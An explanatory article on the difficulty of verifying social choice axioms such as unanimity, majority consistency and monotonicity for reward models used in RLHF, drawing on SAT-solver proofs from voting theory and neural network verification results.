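# Computational barriers to verifying aggregation axioms for reward models

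## What it means to verify an aggregation axiom for a reward model

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Companies that build language models train a reward model on human comparisons ("this answer is better than that one"), then adjust the language model to produce responses with higher scores. Raters often disagree, and fitting a reward model, like counting votes, combines their conflicting judgments into a single result.

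Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how individual preferences combine into a collective decision. Its axioms are precise conditions for judging voting rules. One such axiom requires that if everyone prefers one option to another, the result must rank that option higher. Verifying an axiom for a reward model means proving that the condition holds or finding a case where it fails. This can be trivial or infeasible, depending on whether the proof concerns a training procedure, one trained model and its dataset, or one network and all its possible inputs.

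### From comparisons to one score

In the usual pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes two responses to a prompt and a rater picks the better one. Social choice papers call a rater a "voter" and a response a "candidate" or "alternative". The rater is normally a person, but it can also be a written principle. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat principles such as helpfulness or low toxicity as voters, each with its own ranking of responses.

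Let $D$ be the dataset of triples $(x, y^+, y^-)$, each recording that a rater preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$ on the prompt $x$. Developers choose the parameters $\theta$ of the reward model $r_\theta$ to minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in D}\log\Bigl(1+e^{-(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-))}\Bigr).$$

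A comparison adds about 0.69 to the sum when the two scores are equal, 0.05 when the preferred response scores three points higher, and 3.05 when it scores three points lower. If a rater prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$, then minimising the loss finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely.

That reading treats raters as noisy measures of one true quality, so any disagreement between them is measurement error. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, object that people can legitimately disagree because they hold different values. More data will not remove such disagreement. The fitted model still gives each response a single score, so it compromises between those values, whether or not anyone chose how it should do so.

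An example with three raters and three responses shows this. Raters 1 and 2 rank $a$ above $b$ above $c$, and rater 3 ranks $b$ above $c$ above $a$. Each rater compares all three pairs. Of the nine comparisons, $a$ wins four, $b$ wins four and $c$ wins one. Suppose each response's score can be adjusted independently. Only differences between scores matter, so set $r(c)=0$. The loss is then smallest at $r(a)=r(b)=\ln 5\approx 1.61$. The model ties $a$ with $b$, although two of the three raters prefer $a$ to $b$.

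The Borda rule, a classical voting rule, explains the tie. It scores a response by its chance of beating a randomly drawn competitor according to a randomly drawn rater. Halpern and colleagues recount that, in an idealised setting with complete comparison data and unconstrained scores, the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. Many developers first replace the raters' individual choices with the majority's choice on each pair. This preprocessing step changes the voting rule to Copeland, which counts pairwise majority contests won, and in the example $a$ then comes out ahead of $b$.

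Such differences grow at the next stage, when developers optimise the language model (the "policy") against the reward. The standard objective is a high expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Its exact solution is

$$\pi^\star(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty and a harder push towards reward. Suppose every rater prefers $b$ to $c$, the starting model writes the two equally often, and the reward model wrongly puts $c$ ahead by 0.1. With $\beta=1$ the optimised model writes $c$ about 1.1 times as often as $b$. With $\beta=50$ it writes $c$ about 148 times as often, and the response that everybody preferred has nearly vanished.

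### The axioms

A profile is a list of rankings, one for each rater; the three rankings above form a profile. An aggregation rule maps each profile to a collective ranking or a reward function. Fitting free scores with the Bradley–Terry loss is one such rule, and it maps the example profile to the scores 1.61, 1.61 and 0.

Pareto optimality (PO), also known as unanimity, requires that if every rater prefers one response to another, the preferred one gets the higher reward. In the example, all three raters put $b$ above $c$ and agree on nothing else, so PO requires only $r(b)>r(c)$, which the fitted scores satisfy. Full agreement is rare among large groups of people, but Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom because a method that violates it ignores the strongest possible signal of consensus. Agreement is also much more common when the raters are a handful of written principles. Ge and colleagues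 proved that reward models with fewer degrees of freedom than free scores can fail PO under the same loss.

Pairwise majority consistency (PMC) requires the rewards to reproduce the majority preferences whenever those preferences form a ranking. In the example, majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $a$ to $c$, so PMC requires $r(a)>r(b)>r(c)$, and the fitted scores violate it because of the tie. If rater 2 switches to ranking $c$ above $a$ above $b$, majorities prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$ and $c$ to $a$. No ranking can match all three preferences in this Condorcet cycle, so PMC as a condition on rules places no constraint on the rewards in this case.

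A checker's result can depend on which definition of PMC it uses. A linear reward model computes the inner product of a parameter vector and a response's fixed feature vector, which limits the rankings it can produce. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses, each with one feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can produce only two of the six strict rankings of these responses. If the majority ranking is one of the other four, the definition that Ge and colleagues use places no requirement on the rule, while every linear reward fails under the definition that Nasipuri and colleagues use.

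Data monotonicity requires that adding a comparison in favour of a response to the dataset does not lower that response's score. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) formalises this with an ordering of datasets. A dataset $D'$ favours $a$ relative to $D$ if one can get from $D$ to $D'$ by appending comparisons that put $a$ above another response with maximal strength, or by shifting existing comparisons towards $a$. A training method is monotone if the score of $a$ under $D'$ is never below its score under $D$.

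Their counterexample is a linear reward model with parameters $(\beta_1,\beta_2)$ and the feature vectors $(1,0)$ for $a$, $(2,0)$ for $b$ and $(0,1)$ for $c$. Rater 1 prefers $a$ to $b$ and rater 2 prefers $b$ to $a$, so their votes cancel, and a slight penalty on large parameters makes all three responses score 0. Rater 3 then also prefers $a$ to $b$. Because $b$ has the larger first feature, the model can favour $a$ only if $\beta_1$ is negative, and the fitted value is about $-0.69$. The score of $a$ drops to $-0.69$ and that of $b$ to $-1.39$, while $c$ stays at 0. The extra vote for $a$ has therefore moved it below $c$, although no rater compared the two.

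Whether this counts as a violation depends on what "lower" means. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pairwise monotonicity, where the lead $r(a)-r(b)$ must not shrink, from individual-score monotonicity, where $r(a)$ itself must not fall. Here the lead grew from 0 to 0.69 while the score fell, which violates individual-score monotonicity but not pairwise monotonicity. The paper also defines a version for the probability that the language model writes $a$, and local versions, which cover only an added comparison of vanishingly small weight.

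A trained network satisfies input monotonicity for a chosen input if raising that input, with the others held constant, never lowers the output. Suppose three principles (helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness) act as raters that give each response a numerical score, and a small network combines the scores into the reward $u_1+u_2+u_3-2\max(0,u_1-2)$, where $\max(0,t)$ is the ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks. Responses with scores $(1,1,1)$, $(2,1,1)$ and $(3,1,1)$ receive rewards of 3, 4 and 3, so raising helpfulness from 2 to 3 lowers the reward by one point. Input monotonicity is closely related to PO. If a network is monotone in every input and every rater scores $a$ at least as high as $b$, then the reward for $a$ is at least as high as the reward for $b$, because one can move from the scores of $b$ to those of $a$ by raising one input at a time, and no step lowers the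 reward.

### Three questions with different quantifiers

Authors say of a rule, of a trained model and of a network alike that it "satisfies" an axiom. For a rule $F$ that turns a profile $\pi$ into a reward function $r_{F(\pi)}$, PO is the statement

$$\forall \pi\;\;\forall a,b:\quad (\forall i:\ a\succ_i b)\;\Rightarrow\; r_{F(\pi)}(a)>r_{F(\pi)}(b),$$

where $a\succ_i b$ means that rater $i$ prefers $a$ to $b$. Ge and colleagues define their axioms over all profiles in this way. One bad profile refutes the statement, and testing good ones proves it only if the test covers them all.

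With one trained reward model $r$ and one profile $\pi$ both held fixed, much less remains:

$$\forall (a,b)\in U(\pi):\quad r(a)>r(b).$$

$U(\pi)$ is the set of pairs $(a, b)$ in which every rater prefers $a$ to $b$. Nasipuri and colleagues write the axioms in this form. For PMC, when the majority preferences contain no cycle, they replace $U(\pi)$ with the set of pairs in which a strict majority prefers $a$ to $b$. A thousand responses make 499,500 pairs, so an ordinary computer can check them all if the rankings are complete.

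Input monotonicity involves a fixed network $N$, a region $A$ of inputs and a chosen input $i$. Writing $e_i$ for the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the statement is

$$\forall x,x'\in A\;\;\forall t\ge 0:\quad x'=x+t\,e_i\;\Rightarrow\; N(x)\le N(x').$$

This is the monotonicity problem in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026). It involves no profile and no training, but its inputs form a continuum, so checking them one by one is impossible.

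Evidence for one of these statements often gets taken as evidence for another. A trained model can respect every unanimous pair in its own dataset even though the rule behind it fails on other profiles. In the other direction, a theorem that a rule fails PO guarantees that some bad profile exists and leaves open whether any real dataset resembles it. Passing from a rule to a model also assumes that training reached the minimum of the loss, which is hard to establish for a large neural network. Data monotonicity belongs with the statements about rules, because it compares the results of two training runs:

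$$\forall a\;\;\forall D,D':\quad D'\text{ favours }a\text{ relative to }D\;\Rightarrow\; r_{F(D')}(a)\ge r_{F(D)}(a).$$

Inspecting a single trained network cannot settle it, however thorough the inspection.

### What a verifier can prove, and at what cost

A verifier is a program that tries to prove such a statement. In the scheme used in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), it returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, so an unsound verifier can certify a network that breaks the axiom. It is complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" for a property that holds.

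Researchers in the field treat a wrong verdict as much worse than no verdict. At the 2026 neural network verification competition, a correct verdict earned 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing, and a wrong verdict lost 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers' specifications describe the counterexample rather than the desired behaviour, so a tool proves a property by showing that no input meets the description and refutes it by finding one that does.

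SAT solvers allow the same approach when everything in the problem is finite. A SAT solver decides whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. If the formula describes a profile on which a rule breaks an axiom, a result of "unsatisfiable" proves that the rule satisfies the axiom for elections of that size.

Complexity theory sorts such problems by how their running time grows. NP is the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For example, satisfiability is in NP, and the certificate is a satisfying assignment. co-NP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone in a given input variable is in co-NP, because two inputs that violate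 monotonicity are a certificate for "no".

Co-NP-complete problems are the hardest problems in co-NP. They are as hard as proving that a propositional formula has no satisfying assignment, and they have no known polynomial-time method. Checking monotonicity of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete. Wurm proves this for a single chosen input, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) contains an earlier proof. Wurm also shows why the problem is in co-NP. A ReLU network is equivalent to a formula built from linear equations and inequalities, whose length is proportional to the network's size. A 1985 theorem by Sontag shows that a property is in co-NP if it adds only a single block of "for all inputs" to such a formula. The classification describes the worst case, so a solver may still check a particular network quickly.

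*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists the certification of learned aggregation mechanisms as an open problem. For reward models, there are four main obstacles. First, $n$ raters and $m$ responses give $(m!)^n$ possible profiles of strict rankings, which is 216 for three raters and three responses but about $6\times10^{20}$ for ten raters and five responses. Second, a reward model must score any text, including responses that no rater has seen, whereas an election has a short list of candidates. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) puts this difference at the centre of its comparison. Third, each rater compares only a few pairs, and PO in Hollender and Kraiczy's version does not apply to a pair that even one rater skipped. Fourth, a reward model's aggregation rule is defined only as whatever minimises the loss, so a verifier has to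 reason about the outcome of an optimisation instead of an explicit formula.

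## Small elections checked by SAT solvers

Social choice theorists began using SAT solvers to prove theorems in 2009, when Tang and Lin did so for Arrow's impossibility theorem. The theorem concerns rules that turn voters' rankings of at least three alternatives into one collective ranking. If such a rule ranks one alternative above another whenever every voter does (PO), and if its ranking of any two alternatives depends only on how the voters rank those two, then it always copies the same voter's ranking. Tang and Lin proved by hand that a counterexample of any size would yield one with two voters and three alternatives, and they checked that case by computer. There are 36 profiles (pairs of voter rankings) in that case, and a rule can map each to any of six rankings, which makes $6^{36}\approx 10^{28}$ possible rules. Chatterjee and Sen (2014), in *Automated Reasoning in Social Choice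 Theory*, note that a standard processor can finish the search within a second.

### One variable for each profile and outcome

The encoding fixes the number of voters $n$ and the number of alternatives $m$. It has one true/false variable $x_{R,o}$ for every profile $R$ and possible outcome $o$, which is true if the rule maps $R$ to $o$. The first group of clauses makes the rule a function by requiring each profile to have exactly one outcome. Each axiom then adds more clauses.

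Two voters who must choose a single winner from $a$ and $b$ are enough to show the whole procedure. Let $P$ be the profile in which voter 1 prefers $a$ and voter 2 prefers $b$, and let $Q$ be the profile with these ballots exchanged. The function clauses for $P$ are

$$(x_{P,a}\vee x_{P,b})\wedge(\neg x_{P,a}\vee\neg x_{P,b}),$$

and those for $Q$ look the same. Anonymity requires that the outcome not depend on who cast which ballot. Exchanging the voters turns $P$ into $Q$, so the winner must stay the same:

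$$(\neg x_{P,a}\vee x_{Q,a})\wedge(\neg x_{P,b}\vee x_{Q,b}).$$

Neutrality requires that renaming the alternatives rename the winner in the same way. Exchanging the names $a$ and $b$ also turns $P$ into $Q$, so the winner must change:

$$(\neg x_{P,a}\vee x_{Q,b})\wedge(\neg x_{P,b}\vee x_{Q,a}).$$

If $a$ wins at $P$, both alternatives must win at $Q$, which the function clauses forbid. The same happens if $b$ wins at $P$. No assignment satisfies the formula, so no rule that always picks a single winner treats the two voters alike and the two alternatives alike.

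An unsatisfiable formula therefore means that every rule for elections of this size breaks at least one of the axioms at some profile. If the formula is satisfiable, the assignment that the solver returns is a rule, written as a table with one row for each profile.

The number of profiles limits the method. Two voters and five alternatives give $(5!)^2=14{,}400$ profiles, while twelve voters and four alternatives give $24^{12}\approx 3.7\times10^{16}$. Forty raters who each rank ten responses, a modest panel for a reward model, give about $10^{262}$.

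Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, worked with the 14,400. The rules return a full ranking, as a reward function does when one sorts responses by score. They should satisfy anonymity, PO (which Lederer calls unanimity), and strategyproofness, which means that no voter can get an output closer to their true ranking by submitting a false one. Closeness is measured by the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs that two rankings order differently. The Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, is not strategyproof. In Lederer's example with five voters, it returns $dabc$, which disagrees with voter 4's true ranking $bcda$ on four pairs. If voter 4 swaps $b$ and $c$ on the ballot, the rule returns $cdab$, which disagrees with the true ranking on only three pairs.

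Lederer saves clauses by building two of the axioms into the variables. A profile becomes an unordered collection of rankings, so anonymity holds automatically. PO needs no clauses either, because rankings that contradict a unanimous pair get no variable. That leaves strategyproofness. Suppose $R'$ differs from $R$ only in that a voter with the true ranking $\succ$ reports something else, and suppose the ranking $\rhd'$ is closer to $\succ$ than $\rhd$ is. Then the rule must not choose $\rhd$ at $R$ and $\rhd'$ at $R'$:

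$$\neg x_{R,\rhd}\vee\neg x_{R',\rhd'}.$$

For two voters and five alternatives, the formula has 227,880 variables and 59,445,060 clauses. Using one variable for every pair of profile and ranking would have required 1,728,000 variables. A solver proved the formula unsatisfiable in less than a minute, and did the same for four voters and four alternatives.

This impossibility applies to reward models even if nobody encodes a reward model for the solver. Given complete comparisons and unconstrained scores, the Bradley–Terry optimum ranks responses by their Borda scores. This ranking does not depend on who made which comparison, and it places one response above another whenever all raters do. Lederer's theorem, once extended to larger elections, therefore implies that with five or more responses and an even number of raters, some rater in some profile gains by misreporting. Lederer also proves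 by hand that under every positional scoring rule, including Borda, even a voter whose true ranking is the reverse of the output can sometimes improve the output by lying.

### Fewer rows through symmetry and majority margins

Ignoring the voters' names shrinks the table by a factor of at most $n!$. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, counted how much further the reduction can go for elections with six voters. The last column of the table keeps only the majority graph, which records who wins each pairwise contest but not by how much.

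| Alternatives | Profiles | Ignoring voters' names | Ignoring alternatives' names as well | Majority graphs, up to renaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 46,656 | 462 | 83 | 7 |
| 4 | 191,102,976 | 475,020 | 19,941 | 42 |
| 5 | 2,985,984,000,000 | 4,690,625,500 | 39,096,565 | 582 |

With forty raters and ten responses, there are still about $10^{214}$ profiles after ignoring the raters' names. Keeping only the pairwise results reduces the number far more, but this assumes that the rule depends only on those results.

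Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, needed that assumption to make progress. They study a conflict between two axioms for rules that elect one winner. Condorcet-consistency, the single-winner relative of PMC, requires a rule to elect any alternative that beats every other in a pairwise majority contest. Participation requires that no voter get a worse winner by voting than by abstaining. Moulin proved in 1988 that no rule satisfies both with at least four alternatives and 25 voters, and a 2014 master's thesis lowered the 25 to 21, but the exact threshold remained unknown. For twelve voters and four alternatives, the plain encoding needs about $1.5\times10^{17}$ variables, far more than any computer's memory can hold.

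They therefore looked first at pairwise rules, whose outcome depends only on the majority margins. The margin of $a$ over $b$ is the number of voters who prefer $a$ minus the number who prefer $b$. Four alternatives have six margins, which form a weighted tournament. Elections with up to eleven voters can produce 1,204,215 different weighted tournaments, compared with about $1.6\times10^{15}$ profiles. Each additional voter multiplies the number of profiles by 24, whereas Brandt and colleagues estimated from their enumeration that the number of tournaments grows only about as fast as $1.5^n$ for $n$ voters. Growth is even slower for large electorates, because each of the six margins can take only $n+1$ values, so there are at most $(n+1)^6$ tournaments.

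Their program begins with all margins at zero, adds each of the 24 possible ballots to every tournament found so far, and writes out the clauses for the results. At fifteen voters, the file held 50 million variables and 2 billion clauses and took 6.5 hours to write. The solver then ran for 50 minutes, half of which went to reading the formula.

For pairwise rules, the formula first became unsatisfiable at twelve voters. To remove the assumption that the rule is pairwise, Brandt and colleagues examined a minimal unsatisfiable subset of the clauses, which is a contradictory set that becomes satisfiable if any clause is removed. The profiles behind this subset used only ten of the 24 possible ballots, and all of them contained the same four voters. The researchers then returned to real profiles, but included only those that add ballots from these ten to the four voters, up to twelve voters in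 total. The resulting formula was small enough to solve and again unsatisfiable, which proves the theorem for every rule, pairwise or not.

The resulting proof fits into one diagram. A typical strand begins with a profile at which $a$ wins and two voters hold the ranking $bdca$. These two like $a$ least, so $a$ must still win if they leave; otherwise they would have done better by not voting. A voter with the ranking $acdb$ then joins, and $a$ must still win because it is this voter's favourite. But $c$ now beats every other alternative in a majority contest, so Condorcet-consistency requires that $c$ win. Three strands of this kind, with their mirror images under a relabelling of the alternatives, exclude every possible winner at the starting profile.

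The threshold of twelve voters is exact, because the solver found a rule for eleven voters that satisfies both axioms. The rule is a 28-megabyte text file that lists a winner for each of the 1,204,215 tournaments. If every voter prefers one alternative to another, the rule never elects the second. In 99.8% of the tournaments, its winner also wins under maximin, which elects the alternative whose worst pairwise result is least bad. Nobody has found a shorter description of the rule. If a rule may return a set of tied winners, the threshold depends on how voters compare sets. It is 17 voters if each looks only at the best member of the set and 14 if each looks only at the worst. For rules that return a lottery over the alternatives, the threshold is again twelve, under a strong version of participation.

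The tied-winner results also show that the pairwise assumption can mislead. When voters judge a set of tied winners by its best member, a rule that satisfies both axioms exists for up to 16 voters, but the solver indicated that no pairwise rule does so. Someone who had checked only tournaments would have wrongly concluded that no rule satisfies both axioms. Positive results do carry over, because any pairwise rule that satisfies both axioms shows that such a rule exists.

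Bradley–Terry fitting is pairwise when every rater compares every pair, because the loss depends on the data only through how often each response beats each other response. The compression would then lose no information, but it would still leave too many possibilities to check. Ten responses have 45 margins, and for forty raters the corresponding bound is $41^{45}$, about $4\times10^{72}$. Brandt and colleagues had to stop at five alternatives, where each profile branches into 120 possible ballots.

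Holliday and colleagues proved a theorem that, in practice, a solver can check only by working with margins instead of profiles. One of its axioms excludes spoilers by requiring that an alternative that wins, and would beat a newcomer head to head, remain among the winners after the newcomer enters. Another requires a single winner whenever all the margins differ in size. With four alternatives, no anonymous and neutral rule satisfies both, but a contradiction can appear only with eleven or more voters. Four alternatives have six margins, which are either all odd or all even. None may be zero here, so six different sizes require at least the values 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. In smaller elections the single-winner axiom never applies to four alternatives, and a known rule called Split Cycle satisfies all the axioms. A solver that works through profiles would have to reach eleven voters, and about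 $1.5\times10^{15}$ profiles, before it could find a contradiction.

The SAT solver refuted only pairwise rules, on tournaments with margins from 2 to 12. This is enough because any rule $F$ that satisfies the desired axioms can be turned into a pairwise rule that also satisfies them. The new rule computes the margins of a profile, replaces the profile with a standard one that has the same margins, and applies $F$ to that. It is pairwise because its output depends only on the margins. The difficult part is choosing standard profiles so that the new rule still satisfies the axioms. The textbook way of building a profile from given margins relies on a fixed order of the alternatives, which breaks neutrality, so the proof uses a different construction with 288 voters for four alternatives. The same argument works for some other axioms, including the usual monotonicity of voting rules, which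 requires that a winner who rises on one ballot remain a winner.

### From one size to all sizes

A SAT solver checks one election size at a time. To extend an impossibility result to larger elections, researchers prove that any rule that satisfies the axioms in a larger election would yield one that satisfies them in the small election, where the solver has already shown that none exists.

Lederer does this with two constructions. The first would turn a rule $f$ that satisfies all three axioms for six alternatives and two voters into a rule for five alternatives. The new rule adds a sixth alternative at the bottom of both ballots, applies $f$, and deletes the sixth alternative from the output. PO forces $f$ to rank the sixth alternative last, so deleting it changes no distance, and any successful lie under the new rule would also succeed under $f$. The new rule would therefore satisfy all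 three axioms for five alternatives, which is impossible. The second construction handles more voters by copying every voter $\ell$ times. A lie by one voter in the small election becomes $\ell$ successive lies in the large one. None of them brings the output closer to the true ranking, so together they do not either.

Copying the voters in the two-voter base case extends the impossibility to every even number of voters when there are five or more alternatives. The base case with four alternatives and four voters extends it only to multiples of four. Odd numbers of voters remain open in general, but the impossibility fails for four alternatives and three or five voters, where the solver found rules that satisfy all the axioms.

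The argument of Brandt and colleagues requires more of the rule, because participation compares elections of different sizes. Their rules assign a winner to every non-empty electorate drawn from the pool of voters, so a rule for thirteen voters includes one for twelve, and no voter has to be copied. To add alternatives, they place the new ones at the bottom of every ballot and show that none of them can win. If a bottom alternative won, participation would imply that one still won after any voter left, and so on until one voter remained. But Condorcet-consistency requires that voter's favourite to win. Because the proof uses the rule's winner for every electorate along the way, it would not apply to a rule defined only for panels of exactly twelve raters. It can apply to a training procedure, which accepts any number of raters, but a single trained model comes from only one dataset.

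The axioms must have a suitable form too. Geist and Endriss (2011), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, identified such a form for the related problem of extending a preference over objects to a preference over sets of objects. Their Preservation Theorem covers axioms that quantify over all objects and all sets, and that assert the existence of an object only as a member of a set already mentioned. If such an axiom holds for ten objects, it also holds for any six of them, so an impossibility at six extends to ten. "There are at least three different objects" does not have this form, since deleting objects can make it false. PO has the right kind of form because it applies to all pairs of alternatives, and whatever it requires of ten alternatives it also requires of any five of them.

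Because of that theorem, Geist and Endriss did not need a new induction for each result and could automate the search. They took 20 axioms from the literature and tried around a million combinations on up to eight objects. The search produced 84 impossibility theorems, none of which contains a superfluous axiom. One of them shows that four axioms are jointly inconsistent, although a paper from 2000 had presented them as characterising a particular ranking method.

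### Checking the proof

A solver checks only the formula it is given, so a mistake in the program that writes the formula can make a correct verdict worthless. When the minimal unsatisfiable subset is small, a person can read it as a proof, as with the no-show diagram. But Lederer's smallest subset involves roughly 200 profiles, and the written proof fills more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness more than 3,000 times. For four voters and four alternatives, the computer's argument uses thousands of profiles.

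The alternative is an interactive theorem prover, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by the rules of logic. Lederer and Manuel Eberl used one called Isabelle/HOL to derive the whole theorem from the axioms, including the base cases and the induction. A sceptical reader then has to check only that the axioms are stated correctly in Isabelle. The same development confirms a companion result about Lederer's majority-consistency, which is PMC for rules that return rankings. No strategyproof rule satisfies it with four alternatives and three or more voters. Holliday and colleagues used another prover, Lean, only to verify that one of their formulas correctly expresses the question about voting, and left the search to the solver.

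### Checking one given rule

All of these studies test whether any rule with certain properties exists. Checking whether an already chosen rule satisfies an axiom requires an entirely different encoding. The rule is fixed, so the encoding needs no table of outcomes, and the unknown is the profile. A ballot over four alternatives fits into five bits, because $24\le 2^5$, and a profile of twelve voters into 60. Further variables describe the steps by which the rule computes its outcome, and a last group of clauses states that the outcome breaks the axiom, so a satisfying assignment gives a profile on which the rule violates it. Even forty rankings of ten responses fit into 880 bits, so writing the problem down is no obstacle, although the solver may still take far too long to solve it.

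*An Introduction to Voting Rule Verification* (Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes proving that some properties imply another from proving that an implementation has a property. One technique for checking implementations is bounded model checking, in which a tool unrolls the loops of a vote-counting program up to a fixed number of voters and candidates and translates the result into a formula. *On the Specification and Verification of Voting Schemes* (Beckert, Goré and Schürmann) used this technique to test an existing scheme for electing a board against two criteria for single transferable vote, a method that transfers ballots from elected and eliminated candidates to the voters' next choices.

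A single run of the program on one profile can show that PO fails, but checking anonymity requires comparing the outcomes on two profiles. *Automated Verification for Functional and Relational Properties of Voting Rules* (Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, 2016) handles axioms like anonymity by coupling two evaluations of the same program. Its case study verifies that plurality voting, which elects the alternative with the most first places, satisfies anonymity and elects any alternative that a majority puts first. Data monotonicity also compares two runs, but of a training procedure instead of a vote count.

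The weakness of this technique is that it covers only a bounded number of voters. *A Hoare Logic for Symmetry Properties* (2025) notes this limit in the earlier proof of anonymity by model checking. It proposes a logic for reasoning about symmetries of programs and demonstrates it on two voters and two candidates before turning to larger versions. Deductive verification can avoid the bound, but it takes more human work because somebody has to supply the intermediate claims that a prover then checks. *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (2025) reports a library of four counting programs verified in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier: score voting, instant-runoff voting, Borda count and single transferable vote. The proofs show that each program computes the rule it should, but not that the rule satisfies any particular axiom. Single transferable vote, for example,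 is known to violate participation.

### Any number of voters, and values instead of rankings

In December 2025, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues gave up SAT in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* to remove the number of voters as a parameter. They study elections in which voters approve or disapprove of each candidate to elect a committee of $k$ members. A committee is core-stable if no group of voters can do better with its proportional share of the seats. That is, there is no set $W'$ of at most $k$ candidates for which at least a fraction $|W'|/k$ of the voters approve of more members of $W'$ than of the committee. Whether every election has a core-stable committee is a well-known open problem.

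Copying every voter the same number of times does not affect core stability, so only the share of voters behind each possible ballot matters. The search therefore becomes a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Continuous variables between 0 and 1 hold the shares, and 0/1 variables choose, for every committee, a rival set that some group might prefer. The program maximises these rivals' support beyond what they need. If the maximum is negative, every election with that many candidates has a core-stable committee, whatever the number of voters.

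For up to seven candidates, the maximum was negative for every committee size and always equal to $-1/(k(k+1))$. Seven candidates and three seats require 129 continuous and at most 2,205 binary variables, and a laptop finished in under two and a half hours. With eight candidates and four seats there are up to 11,340 binary variables, and the solver had not finished after 72 hours. With the voters removed from the problem, the number of candidates therefore limits the computation. Berker and colleagues acknowledge that concurrent work by Peters gets further, proving through analysis of one particular voting rule that a core-stable committee exists for up to 15 candidates. Their program assumes no rule, and a variant of it found a counterexample, with four candidates and two seats, to a published conjecture that core stability is equivalent to another fairness axiom.

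Duplicating every rater in the comparison data also leaves the minimizing rewards unchanged when the Bradley–Terry loss has no penalty term, because the loss doubles everywhere. But the loss is not linear in the rewards, so a linear program cannot encode it directly.

*EFX Need Not Exist* (Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different kind of numerical value, the number each agent assigns to every bundle of indivisible goods. A division of the goods among the agents is envy-free up to any good (EFX) if each agent values their own bundle at least as much as any other agent's bundle with any one good removed. Whether such a division always exists had been the central open question of the field.

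Agents' values for bundles range over a continuum, but the definition of EFX only compares two bundles at a time. The encoding therefore replaces the numbers with one variable for each agent and pair of bundles, which is true if the agent values the second bundle more. Some clauses require these comparisons to form a consistent ordering in which adding goods never makes a bundle worse. Others require every division to fail EFX. A satisfying assignment is then a counterexample, since numbers can be chosen afterwards to fit each agent's ordering.

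With three agents and six goods, the solver proved in about half a second that no counterexample exists. With seven goods it took about 30 hours and produced a 35-gigabyte proof, although the simplified formula had only 680,779 clauses. Lederer's case had 59 million clauses and took less than a minute, so the size of a formula is a poor guide to solving time. Eight goods looked hopeless. The researchers believed that an EFX division always exists, and they tried to guide the solver with seven facts that had emerged late in the proof for seven goods. To their surprise, it found a counterexample after 20 hours, and a second solver found one after three.

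Separate programs confirmed the result by trying all divisions of the eight goods, and the authors later found a symmetric counterexample that a person can verify by hand. The negative result for seven goods was harder to trust because there is no example to inspect. The authors verified the encoding in Lean and ran the 35-gigabyte proof through an independent checker, and later also found a proof by hand. The counterexample does not cover additive values, where a bundle is worth the sum of its goods, and the additive case is still open for four or more agents.

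### What a reward model lacks

PO and PMC also depend only on which of two responses has the higher reward, so for a short list of responses, one could replace the rewards with an ordering, as Akrami and colleagues did with the values of bundles. An ordering is not enough to check individual-score monotonicity, because an added vote for a response can lower its score, and so violate the axiom, without changing the ordering. Chatterjee and Sen consider such methods unlikely to help with problems that involve cardinal values, because these problems "inherently lack finiteness". They note that even characterising the Borda rule would require the solver to establish that certain numbers exist.

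A reward model also has no finite list of alternatives, and induction does not automatically extend results from small elections to cover it. Induction can extend an impossibility from five responses to any larger number, as Lederer's does, because a bad profile over five responses remains bad when more are added. But a rule that satisfies an axiom on all profiles over five responses may still violate it on six.

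In the existence proofs, the solver can choose the outcome for each profile separately, subject only to the axioms. For reward models, one training procedure determines the rewards for all profiles, so the relevant question is whether a given rule satisfies the axioms. To check this, a model checker needs a program it can unroll. Vote counting is a loop over ballots, but the number of steps needed to minimise a loss over real-valued parameters depends on the data.

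## A linear reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss

The Bradley–Terry rule gives a model checker no program to unroll, and in general no formula gives the rewards that minimise the loss. Ge and colleagues nevertheless proved by hand that the rule violates both PO and PMC for linear reward models. Four responses are enough to show this.

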